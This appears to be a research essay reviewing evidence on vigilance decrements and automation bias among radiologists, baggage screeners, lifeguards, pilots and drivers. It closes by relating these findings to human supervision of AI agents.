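Some eye-tracking data support the claim about dismissal. As eight experienced radiologists read 50 mammograms, the time they spent looking at suspicious places fell by an average of 0.6 seconds between the beginning and end of the session, but the time they took to first look at an abnormality did not change.

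The model doesn't explain why the criterion starts out loose. Angus Craig's account of the decrement, in which observers overestimate the signal rate and then correct themselves, makes sense for students but fits less well with people who read 5,000 cases a year and know how rare cancer is. Yet English readers became looser again after every break. In the first session after at least eight hours away, their recall rate fell from about 5 percent of women to 3.5 percent. When the researchers counted every break of 20 minutes or more, it fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already noticed that seven readers at one centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

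This affects how to interpret the old finding that rest restores performance. If a break loosens people's criterion for reporting a signal, they will detect more signals afterwards but also raise more false alarms. Researchers who count only detections will then record a full recovery.

### The Norwegian readers

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) reported a decline in a very similar job in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian screening programme between 2012 and 2018, and counted a batch as over when a radiologist entered no score for 15 minutes. In Norway, two radiologists each score a case from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either sends it to a joint discussion.

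| | 10th case | 200th case |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the radiologist flagged | 88.6% | 84.8% |
| Healthy women the radiologist flagged | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| d' | 2.83 | 2.80 |
| c | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The percentages are estimates from the researchers' model, and the last two rows are calculated from them with the usual formulas. Hits and false alarms both fell, d' barely changed, and the criterion became stricter, so the Norwegian result is almost a textbook case of a criterion shift.

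The Norwegian result also conflicts less with the English one than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Norwegian radiologists flagged 4.0 cancers per thousand readings at the 10th case and 3.6 at the 200th, a drop of about 10 percent. The English best estimate is a similar drop of 8 percent, though only the Norwegian decline was statistically significant.

The Norwegian estimate has its own weaknesses. Backmann and colleagues counted a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the cancer, so cancers that both overlooked are left out, and the detection rates look higher than they were. Radiologists also detected far more cancers in the first three cases of a batch (7.2 per thousand) than after the 66th (3.8 per thousand). The researchers suspect that radiographers or first readers sometimes told a colleague about a worrying image, and the colleague then read it first. They left those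 three cases out of the model, but if the obvious cancers tended to be read first, the remaining ones would be harder to spot, and detection would seem to fall for that reason alone.

Reading also became faster, from a median of 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 seconds at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that the faster reading accounts for 17 percent of the fall in detected cancers. If so, most of the fall has another cause, and the obvious candidate is that readers became stricter in judging what they saw.

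Whether radiologists do worse as they become stricter over many cases depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At the 200th case, a Norwegian radiologist flagged about 15 fewer healthy women per thousand than at the 10th, and 0.4 fewer women with cancer. The radiologist therefore avoided nearly 40 false alarms for each additional cancer missed. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this trade is worthwhile, since a second radiologist may still catch the cancer, and a false alarm often ends at the joint discussion without the woman knowing.

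### Radiologists in the laboratory

Larger declines appeared when radiologists read test sets. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) re-analysed six earlier experiments, merging two of them. Between 8 and 22 people took part in each, and about half the cases were abnormal. The table gives the change in percentage points from the start to the end of a session.

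| Session | Abnormal cases detected | Normal cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15* | +8* |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | +7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | +27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | +5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | +3 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.)

Readers showed no sign of decline in the short mammogram sessions, and readers of the bone X-rays improved. Readers of the chest X-rays became somewhat stricter about calling an image abnormal. Performance fell sharply only on the CT scans. Between the first and last 25 cases, the share of abnormal scans that readers rated certainly abnormal fell from 61 to 32 percent, and the share they rated certainly normal rose from 10 to 41 percent. A stricter criterion could hardly explain this unless false alarms were already very rare, because readers' accuracy on normal scans improved so little.

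The CT experiment was unusual because the experimenters fixed the speed at which the images scrolled past, and it had the most images per case. The researchers point out that laboratory observers decline most when the pace is fixed and the load is heavy. They add that nobody had designed the six experiments to study time on task, that they chose them because they had the data, and that they did not correct for multiple tests.

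Experience didn't clearly protect readers in these sessions. Experienced readers were more accurate on the chest X-rays overall and improved slightly more over time on the bone X-rays, but experience made no significant difference on the CT scans. Other American data suggest that experience matters over a whole day. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes about 97,000 screening examinations in Rhode Island. When radiologists with five years' experience or less used a newer, more laborious form of mammography, their odds of recalling a woman rose by 11.5 percent with every hour of the day. The more experienced radiologists' recall rates did not rise. These results concern time of day, not time since a break, and the increase in recalls is the opposite of what happens within a session.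 They are evidence that experience helps keep the threshold for recalling women steady, but the article gives no figures for missed cancers.

### Baggage screeners

European rules let airport security officers inspect X-ray images of bags for only 20 minutes at a time. For *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues obtained permission to relax the limit at one international airport for four months. They randomly divided screeners into a group that could work for up to 60 minutes and a group that kept to about 20. They analysed only the people who had completed at least eight sessions, 22 in the first group and 19 in the second. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The airport's software planted pictures of threats in about 2 percent of the bags so the researchers could measure detections.

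The long-session group detected 85.5 percent of the planted threats and the other group 85.7 percent. However, the effect of time on task depended on workload. At an average workload, each standard deviation of extra time on the task reduced the odds of a detection by about 7 percent, which could be chance. At a workload one standard deviation above average, it reduced them by about 19 percent. At one standard deviation below average, the odds rose slightly. Screeners also became quicker and sent fewer bags for a hand search as time went on.

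Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez found much the same in 2016 with records from another airport. Detection stayed level when screeners judged few images a minute, but above 5.4 images a minute it fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30.

Buser and colleagues conclude that screeners under pressure save effort by hurrying, but their measure of workload makes this hard to confirm. They measured workload as the number of images a screener had judged per minute since the session began, which depends on how many passengers arrive and how fast the screener chooses to work. Hurrying raises this number, so it may be partly a cause of the high measured workload rather than a response to it. An experiment that controlled the flow of bags would settle this.

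The long sessions also averaged only 35 minutes. The 15 screeners who answered a survey said on average that it became hard to continue after about 39 minutes and that the best length was about 32. In an earlier simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, had professional screeners work for a full hour, with or without ten-minute breaks. Performance did not fall in either group, though the people without breaks reported more distress. In the airport study, differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, date and hour of the day combined. An airport might therefore gain more from selecting screeners carefully or coaching the weaker ones than from shortening everyone's sessions.

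### Threats that are hardly ever there

Screeners detected 86 percent of planted images, but in an undercover test of American airport security, screeners failed to detect over 70 percent of the mock knives, guns and explosives, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because testers try to hide their weapons well, while screeners see planted images every shift. The test also didn't track time on the task, so it measured the level of performance rather than any decline over time.

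According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners need more evidence before reporting a threat when threats are scarce, which probably accounts for some of the misses. This is consistent with the earlier test of newly trained American screeners, who detected more threats after a burst of frequent ones. In one of Wolfe's baggage experiments, novices missed more and more targets over a session when 2 percent of bags contained one, but not when targets were common.

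Radiologists seem to show the same effect, though the evidence is mixed. Researchers have found it in searches for blood clots and nodules in the lungs, but not in one experiment that varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays from 2 to 28 percent.

Expertise should reduce the effect but not remove it. Suppose one observer has a d' of 2.5 and an expert has a d' of 3.5. Both know exactly how rare the signal is and give equal weight to hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. If each uses the ideal cutoff, they detect the following shares of signals.

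| Signals | Observer with d' of 2.5 | Expert with d' of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 items | 28% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 items | 7% | 41% |

The expert does far better, and the relative advantage is largest when signals are rarest. But an expert who is perfectly rational by this standard still misses most signals when they appear in one case in a thousand. Airports want screeners to use a much looser criterion, since a missed bomb is worse than an unnecessary search. Knowing more about what bombs look like will not by itself teach screeners to use one.

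### Lifeguards

Lifeguards have less control over their pace, since a swimmer in trouble may be visible for only seconds. Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, tested 108 working lifeguards on a simulated pool with 32 bathers. Over an hour, 11 of the bathers sank one at a time, each taking 30 seconds to go under, and the lifeguards had to click to report each one. Twenty lifeguards had more than 100 months' experience, 41 had a year or less, and 47 were in between.

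Experience delayed the decline in lifeguards' detection of drownings but didn't prevent it, as Sharpe and Smith note in their discussion. Their abstract describes a gradual decline "regardless of the lifeguards' levels of experience", but the change over time differed between groups, and this difference was highly significant. The experienced lifeguards detected 27 percentage points more of the drownings than the intermediate group and 44 more than the novices. Their performance fell significantly below its starting level only at the seventh drowning, 35 minutes into the task, whereas the intermediate group's did so by the second, at ten minutes. By the sixth drowning, the novices were detecting none, so their performance could not fall further.

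The ten-minute limit that Sharpe and Tyndall quote for trained lifeguards therefore matches this study's middle group but is shorter than its most experienced people could manage.

It is uncertain how much later the veterans declined. Each lifeguard gave one yes-or-no result per drowning, and there were only 20 veterans, compared with 47 people in the intermediate group. A drop has to be larger to count as significant in a smaller group, so some of the gap between 10 and 35 minutes may come from the difference in group size. The researchers also didn't record false alarms, so the results would look the same if veterans were just more willing to click, or stayed willing for longer.

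Sharpe and Smith's eye-tracking results add little, because the paper contradicts itself. They say that experienced lifeguards held their gaze on each spot for longer than novices did, and treat this as a sign of skill, but the averages they report are 2.5 seconds for experienced lifeguards and 3.2 seconds for novices.

Selection might also explain the veterans' advantage. They had worked as lifeguards for 15 years on average, in a job that most people leave quickly.

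### Radar and power controllers

The wartime radar reports describe a drop in performance after 30 minutes for crews searching for submarines and after 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft. The best modern comparison is *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau, 1995). The operators worked for the joint American and Canadian air defence command and had to notice every aircraft entering Canadian airspace. The experimenters mixed simulated aircraft into the live traffic and measured how long operators took to respond.

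Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list Pigeau's study as one of 16 operators with no decrement. According to Pigeau's abstract, however, a decline can occur in the real task, although it is weaker than in laboratory studies, and operators on the midnight shift are particularly prone to it. The discrepancy matters here because the mammography data also suggest a weak decline.

In a laboratory version of the job, air traffic controllers detected targets faster and missed fewer than people from outside the profession, but after 90 minutes both groups had slowed by about the same amount. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded the brain activity of professional controllers during 45-minute simulations. As vigilance fell, their brain activity changed in much the same way as that of students doing a simple reaction-time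 test. This suggests that experts' alertness fades like other people's, though brain recordings don't measure how many aircraft they would have missed.

Mark Wiggins's group has tested whether operators who make better use of cues find monitoring less taxing. Small, Wiggins and Loveday (2014), in *Cue-based processing capacity, cognitive load*, gave power system operators and engineering students a short vigilance task in a simulated control room. People with different levels of cue utilisation had different patterns of response times over successive trials, even after the researchers controlled for experience.

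Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, then studied 38 electricity network controllers during their normal work. They first assessed each controller's cue utilisation with the group's tests. During two 20-minute periods of a working day, a forehead sensor measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which rises with mental effort. In the first period, it rose 1.1 percent above its resting level among controllers with higher cue utilisation and 2.2 percent among the others. The figures for the second period were almost the same.

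This supports the idea that expertise makes each judgement take less mental effort. Years of service don't explain the result, since the controllers with higher scores had, if anything, spent less time in the industry. Sturman and colleagues also say that such operators probably use up their mental resources more slowly. Their measurements don't establish that, because oxygen levels did not change significantly over the 20 minutes in either group. They also didn't measure whether controllers detected faults. A controller whose brain is working less hard could be efficient or paying less attention, and only a count of missed faults would show which.

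### Twelve occupational studies

Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer (2026), in *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, give the most pessimistic summary of work like this. They searched for experiments and field studies of vigilance at work and found 12, from the military, healthcare, nuclear power, air traffic control and water safety. They report consistent declines that begin within 5 to 15 minutes and are often very large.

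Their paper is a scoping review, which maps existing research without pooling the results or necessarily grading their quality. They note that the studies rely heavily on laboratory simulations, so the consistency may come from features the simulations share. The sectors listed in the abstract don't include airport security, where time on the task had little effect at normal workloads, or CCTV surveillance, one of the clearest examples of a monitoring job.

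The effect sizes also need careful interpretation. The review often reports values of partial eta squared above 0.7. A value of 0.7 means roughly that time accounts for 70 percent of the variation left after removing stable differences between people. The value can be large even when the drop is modest, if everyone drops by a similar amount. It also depends on what the researchers measured. In the lifeguard experiment, also led by Sharpe, the value for the effect of time was 0.73 for the length of each gaze but only 0.21 for the detection of drownings.

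The review also found that expertise and working memory capacity both significantly affected the outcomes. This finding is more favourable to training, because an employer can give people experience but can't easily increase their working memory.

### What explains the disagreement

High stakes alone don't keep detection steady. The wartime crews were looking for submarines that could sink a convoy, and their detection declined within the hour. The Norwegian radiologists were reading real women's mammograms and the airport screeners were doing their real job, and both groups detected less under some conditions. Stakes may still matter, since radiologists behave differently when they know a reading is only a test.

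Among radiologists, performance declined most steeply on CT scans, half of which were abnormal, and least steeply in clinics where one woman in a hundred had cancer. Both the vigilance and prevalence accounts predict the opposite, a steeper decline where signals are rare. Rarity seems to determine how strict a criterion experts apply more than how fast their performance declines.

Control over the pace fits the results better. English and Norwegian readers chose how long to look at each image and when to stop, and their detections fell by a tenth or less over 200 cases. Screeners' performance held steady until the bags came quickly. The large declines came in tasks where observers could not set the pace: the scrolling CT scans, the sinking bathers and the fading blips on a wartime radar screen. The 100 chest X-rays are a partial exception, because readers detected somewhat fewer nodules although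 the experimenters apparently did not hurry them.

These jobs also differ in their signals. Gawron lists brief and simple signals among those most prone to a decrement, but a tumour on a mammogram stays on the screen and is complicated enough to hold an expert's interest. To isolate the effect of pace, an experimenter could show the same radiologists the same mammograms at a fixed rate on one day and at their own rate on another, with the images equally visible throughout. If detection fell only at the fixed rate, an employer could do more for expert monitors by letting them set the pace than by training them further.

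It is still unclear whether the experts learned their steadiness. Researchers can't randomly assign people to 15 years of lifeguarding, so the closest feasible study would test recruits on an hour-long watch in their first month, then test them again every year, including those who resign. If the people who stay were already steadier at the start, selection would explain most of the experts' steadiness. If the same people hold out longer each year, practice on the job is slowing their decline.

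## Whether training helps people supervise reliable automation

Radiologists, baggage screeners and lifeguards look for the signal themselves, but in many other jobs a person monitors a machine that does the looking. Sellen and Horvitz (2023) recount in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* how Lisanne Bainbridge, in a 1983 paper on industrial plants and flight decks, argued that automation takes over the active work and leaves people with the monitoring, which they do badly, while they lose the skills they will need when it fails. Sellen and Horvitz give the example of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, whose pilot relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, became disoriented and lost control as the 747 fell 30,000 feet.

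### How supervision differs from a watch

Mackworth's observers waited minutes for a signal, whereas a person who supervises reliable automation may wait weeks for a failure. The supervisor also usually has other work to do in the meantime and has learned from experience to trust the system.

Failures of automation are harder to recognise than signals on an ordinary watch. An alarm system that misses a fault still shows that all is well, and a diagnostic aid that names the wrong fault still presents its answer confidently. In both cases the supervisor has to work out the right answer, so domain knowledge matters even more.

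The effect of rarity appears in a task that resembles supervision. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), people watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. The display normally turned each dot away at a set point. When a dot of the relevant colour failed to turn, the observer had to press a button before the dot hit the object.

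In one condition half of these dots failed to turn, and in the other 6 percent did. During the first two minutes, people missed 29 percent of common failures and 40 percent of rare ones. Over the next half-hour or so, misses of common failures fell to about 17 percent, while misses of rare ones rose, reaching 76 percent in the last block. The 76 percent is a rough figure because each block contained only two rare failures, but the gap between the conditions clearly widened. In a follow-up, *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions*, Rich, Lowe and colleagues (2024) found that the decline in detection shrank as failures became more frequent.

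Practice may explain part of the difference. People in the frequent condition saw about 250 failures, close to the number Schneider's trainees needed to improve, while those in the rare condition saw only about 30. An operator of a reliable system will not see 250 failures on the job in a whole career.

Reliability also makes checking a poor use of time. Suppose a full check of one automated decision takes a minute and always reveals any error.

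| The system is wrong in | Checking time for each error found |
|---|---|
| 1 decision in 20 | 20 minutes |
| 1 decision in 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 decision in 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

An operator who checks a very reliable system less often than a mediocre one may be allocating time sensibly. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to much of the research. They argued that missing a failure does not prove carelessness, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch would miss some. To show that a person monitors too little, researchers have to compare how often the person checks with how often the situation requires it.

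### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) established the phenomenon in an experiment in which twenty-four people worked through four half-hour sessions on a simulated flight task. They steered to keep a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the person was supposed to notice and step in. The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some people, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

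After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures. Overall they detected about a third, compared with about four-fifths in the group whose system's reliability kept changing. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system because it has usually been reliable.

People detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the system's behavior changed. So they could see the failures, but they looked elsewhere when they had other work. Training that sharpens perception would do little about that. People performed well with the changing system, which suggests giving them reasons to keep looking.

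Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the task more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Roughly half of the people who were also steering and managing fuel missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. People who only watched the gauges did much better. The late misses look like a vigilance decrement, but with one failure per person, the experimenters could not tell whether people had lost sensitivity, adopted a stricter criterion or simply stopped paying attention. Most research on rare failures has this problem, because adding failures to collect more data makes them less rare.

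### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how people monitor a system, while automation bias concerns the decisions they make with it. People show automation bias when they act on a system's advice, or assume all is well because it has not reported a problem, without checking other evidence. In an omission error, the system fails to report a problem and the person does not notice it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the system although better evidence is available.

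In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of this research, Skitka compared how people responded to the same events with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, a little over an hour in all. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half of the students had an aid that announced each event and said which button to press. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that it could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

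Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Because the gauges were never wrong, weighing the evidence sensibly could not have led them to side with the aid, though they might have decided that checking the gauges wasn't worth the effort.

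Skitka describes the omissions as a vigilance decrement, but the report gives no scores for early and late flights, so it shows how well people performed overall and not whether they got worse over time. People were still better off with the aid, unless an error on the events it got wrong did nearly twice as much harm as an error on the others. By Skitka's averages, people with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong.

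Excessive faith in the aid can't be the whole explanation. Students who used it thought it was right about 81 percent of the time, but it was right 94 percent of the time. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors of both kinds, but the group as a whole relied on the aid despite underestimating its accuracy.

### Warnings and orders to check

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The evidence supports them if "prevented" means eliminated, but training can still make a difference, as one of the experiments in Skitka's report shows.

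In that experiment, 144 students, working alone or in pairs, flew four simulated flights with the same sort of aid. Some were told that they could check its instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they had to. A third of the crews were also told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and were taught the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
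|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

Explaining automation bias cut commission errors by about a third. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) also reports that the explanation had no detectable effect on omissions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen changed neither kind of error.

The evidence for the reduction is weaker than the reported F = 12.80 suggests. The averages and standard deviations printed beside it imply an F of about 3.8, which is still above the significance threshold of about 3.1. On those figures, the students told about the bias did reliably better than those told they could check, but their lead over those told they must check could be chance. It is also unclear from the report whether the students told about the bias followed fewer of the correct instructions. If they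 did, some of the gain came from a general reluctance to obey the aid, which would cause errors when the aid was right.

The lack of an effect on omissions is also uncertain. With 32 crews per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of about 1.3 or more from the average of 1.85 omissions, so it would probably have missed the effect of a warning that prevented a third of them.

Still, there is a plausible reason why a warning would help more with commission errors. A wrong instruction appears at a definite moment, and a person who remembers the warning can check it then. When the aid overlooks a problem, nothing appears, so avoiding an omission means watching the gauges for the entire flight. That takes sustained attention, which appeals and briefings failed to produce in Mackworth's observers.

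A second crew member did not help either. If two people each missed 31 percent of the unannounced events independently, both would miss only about 10 percent, and the experiment was large enough to detect that improvement. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the display, and each person may have relied on the other to watch it.

### Pilots and accountability

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making some of them accountable for how they used the automation had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots probably both feel accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that an airline could get pilots to check more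 by making them feel accountable.

Some of the pilots also remembered seeing confirming indications that had not been there. This is a problem for any training that relies on people reviewing their own decisions afterwards, because a pilot who mistakenly remembers checking the other instruments will see nothing to correct.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that accountability did help students, who made fewer errors with the aid when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Extra accountability may add little for professional pilots because they already answer for their decisions. An onlooker who evaluates performance has a similar effect on an ordinary watch, and the benefit to the students would presumably last only as long as they expected someone to judge them.

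Explaining automation bias seems to have helped pilots less than students. In a 2001 study, Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in crews of two, and errors remained common even when the pilots had heard about the bias beforehand. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. It also had far fewer crews than the student experiment, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

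These results support Parasuraman and Manzey's statement that experts are susceptible. So does an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in which professional air traffic controllers were better at finding a particular conflict between aircraft by hand than with an aid that failed to flag it. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that even an experienced radar operator may miss a target that the computer has not highlighted, though he would have seen it without the computer. They note that designers tend to attribute such misses to complacency, and so treat proper training as the natural defence. They consider this too simplistic because, if the highlighting changes how people search, even a well-motivated, distrustful operator could miss the target.

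### Letting people see the automation fail

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin compared telling people that a system can fail with letting them experience a failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Five subsystems kept the oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within limits. When something broke, an aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and recent trends, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks.

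All the students first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day they learned to use it, and the experimenters told all of them that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and after each practice session the experimenter made sure they knew about any it had missed. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

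| | Only warned | Warned, and saw two misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Displays opened per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the aid's first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the aid's second miss | 22% | 18% |

The difference at the first miss is very large and unlikely to be due to chance, even though the groups had only about ten and eleven people. Most of the warned students didn't look, although they knew everything the others knew about the aid in general.

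People without the training caught up after the aid had failed once. Training therefore let people learn what they would also have learned from one real failure, but when nobody was depending on the result. This matters most for very reliable systems. If operators each supervise a system for 1,500 hours a year, and it fails without warning once in 10,000 hours on average, 86 percent of them would not have seen it fail after one year, and about 22 percent still would not have after ten. Without training, most of them would be least prepared for the first failure they met at work.

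Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. Failures changed people's trust and checking more than correct advice did. A few failures can therefore outweigh many uneventful experiences, so exposure training would not need to include many of them. But failures could also make people check too much. In the Berlin experiment, exposure to the misses raised the rate of checking by about a third. A student with two small side tasks can manage that, but an operator who is already busy may not be able to.

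### Failures unlike those practised

The Berlin students' advantage did not extend to the aid's other mistake, a misdiagnosis of the last fault. Seventy-four percent of all the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. Both groups had examined only about 60 percent of the displays needed to confirm the earlier diagnoses. Students who had learned that the alarm could miss a fault evidently still trusted the aid's diagnoses when the alarm did sound.

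An earlier experiment in the same laboratory, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, produced the opposite pattern. The aid gave some trainees false diagnoses during practice. These trainees later cross-checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but looked no harder for faults it had failed to report. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people develop a separate level of trust in each function of a system, so training should include failures of every function.

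It is reasonable for people to distrust only the function they have seen fail. A good smoke alarm may have a poor battery indicator, and one missed flat battery doesn't show that the alarm is bad at detecting smoke. But this kind of learning makes exposure training much harder to design, because trainers can rehearse only the failures they have thought of.

Sauer and colleagues (2016) tested how well such lessons last. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, with an aid that was fully reliable, prone to misdiagnosis or prone to missing faults. A week later, everyone spent three hours with an aid that made both kinds of mistake. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust between the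 groups disappeared during the test.

Together with the Berlin experiments, this suggests that practising one type of failure gives no protection against another, and may even do harm. Someone who has learned that an aid tends to miss faults might reasonably trust the alerts it does give. Sauer's design is more realistic because it tested people a week after training, while the Berlin experiments tested them immediately. But a week is still short compared with the months that usually separate operators' training sessions.

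Checking more doesn't guarantee a correct decision. During earlier faults, the students in Berlin who caught the false diagnosis had checked an average of 89 percent of the relevant displays, compared with 49 percent among those who missed it. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every display needed to detect the aid's error. Training people to look more often would not have helped these students. They either didn't understand the displays or gave the aid's diagnosis more weight than the evidence, and practice in diagnosing faults by hand seems a better remedy for both.

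Sellen and Horvitz note that airline simulator instructors already inject faults routinely, so that pilots learn to diagnose problems as well as fly the aircraft by hand. However, three-quarters of the Berlin students accepted the false diagnosis even after four hours of manual fault-finding.

### How experts watch automated systems

Experience in a field might teach people where to look in a way that no short course could. To test this, Bruder and Hasse (2019) of the German Aerospace Center, in *Differences between experts and novices in the monitoring of automated systems*, tracked the eyes of 21 experienced pilots and air traffic controllers and 33 applicants for aviation jobs. They compared both groups with a model of how people should monitor, and found that the experts distributed their attention more efficiently than the applicants.

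This fits the argument that good monitoring depends on knowing what to expect and when. It is weaker evidence on whether the experts would catch more failures, since the pilots in Mosier's study were experts too. Because reliable automation rarely fails, the experts' efficiency could even be a handicap, as it was for the experienced colleague at the invented panel.

Selection could again explain some of the difference, since the applicants had not yet passed aviation's entrance tests. Bruder and Hasse hope their findings will help both to select trainees and to train them. Instructors who teach the experts' eye movements would have to show that trainees who copy them also learn why the experts look where they do.

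### Supervised driving

Drivers of partly automated cars are the largest group of people who supervise automation, and most of them get no training beyond a manual. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) gave drivers more help than that in three test-track experiments with 106 people. The car steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for half an hour while the driver was supposed to supervise it. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large garbage bag that the automation would not avoid.

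The researchers explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and drivers got reminders when their attention left the road. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) still hit the car or the bag while looking straight at it.

Victor and colleagues attribute this failure to a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not grasp that they had to act, because the car had handled everything else. Unlike the failures on Mackworth's clock, this one did not come from drifting attention, and a system that detects lapses from eye movements would have classified the drivers as attentive. Like the students who opened every display and still accepted the false diagnosis, they had the evidence in front of them. They were already alert, so an instruction to stay alert could hardly have helped.

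Explanations and reminders may still have helped in these experiments, since more drivers might have crashed without them. Reminders that keep people's eyes on the road should prevent crashes caused by looking away. The drivers had also experienced half an hour of flawless driving by the car, which taught them more vividly than any briefing that it could cope.

Professional safety drivers are employed to expect trouble and take over when a test vehicle's automation fails, but they can still become inattentive. In the best-known accident, in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, and also faulted the company for overseeing its drivers poorly and lacking adequate means of countering complacency. One crash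 can't establish how well trained drivers perform on average, but the board's criticism of the company suggests that supervisors' habits depend on more than their training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes the same view. It uses Tesla as its case study of user bias and gives equal attention to technical design and organisations.

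Given the test-track results, the most obvious training to try is exposing drivers to failures. A driver who had felt the car fail to brake for a stationary obstacle would have reason to doubt that it would brake for the next one. If the Berlin findings apply to driving, though, that doubt might not extend to other kinds of failure, and the driver could still trust the car to follow its lane through roadworks.

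## What follows for people who oversee AI systems

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or buying things on a website. Its supervisor may approve individual actions in advance, read its log or summary, or review a finished product such as a long report or a large body of code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use. In 68 percent of them, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

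The job is shifting from approving actions to reviewing results. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had turned these prompts off. Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions by default for most subscribers. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four agents working at once and checks on them when he needs to. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Some set limits beforehand, some watched the agent work and some checked afterwards. How closely they supervised it depended on trust, time pressure and the stakes.

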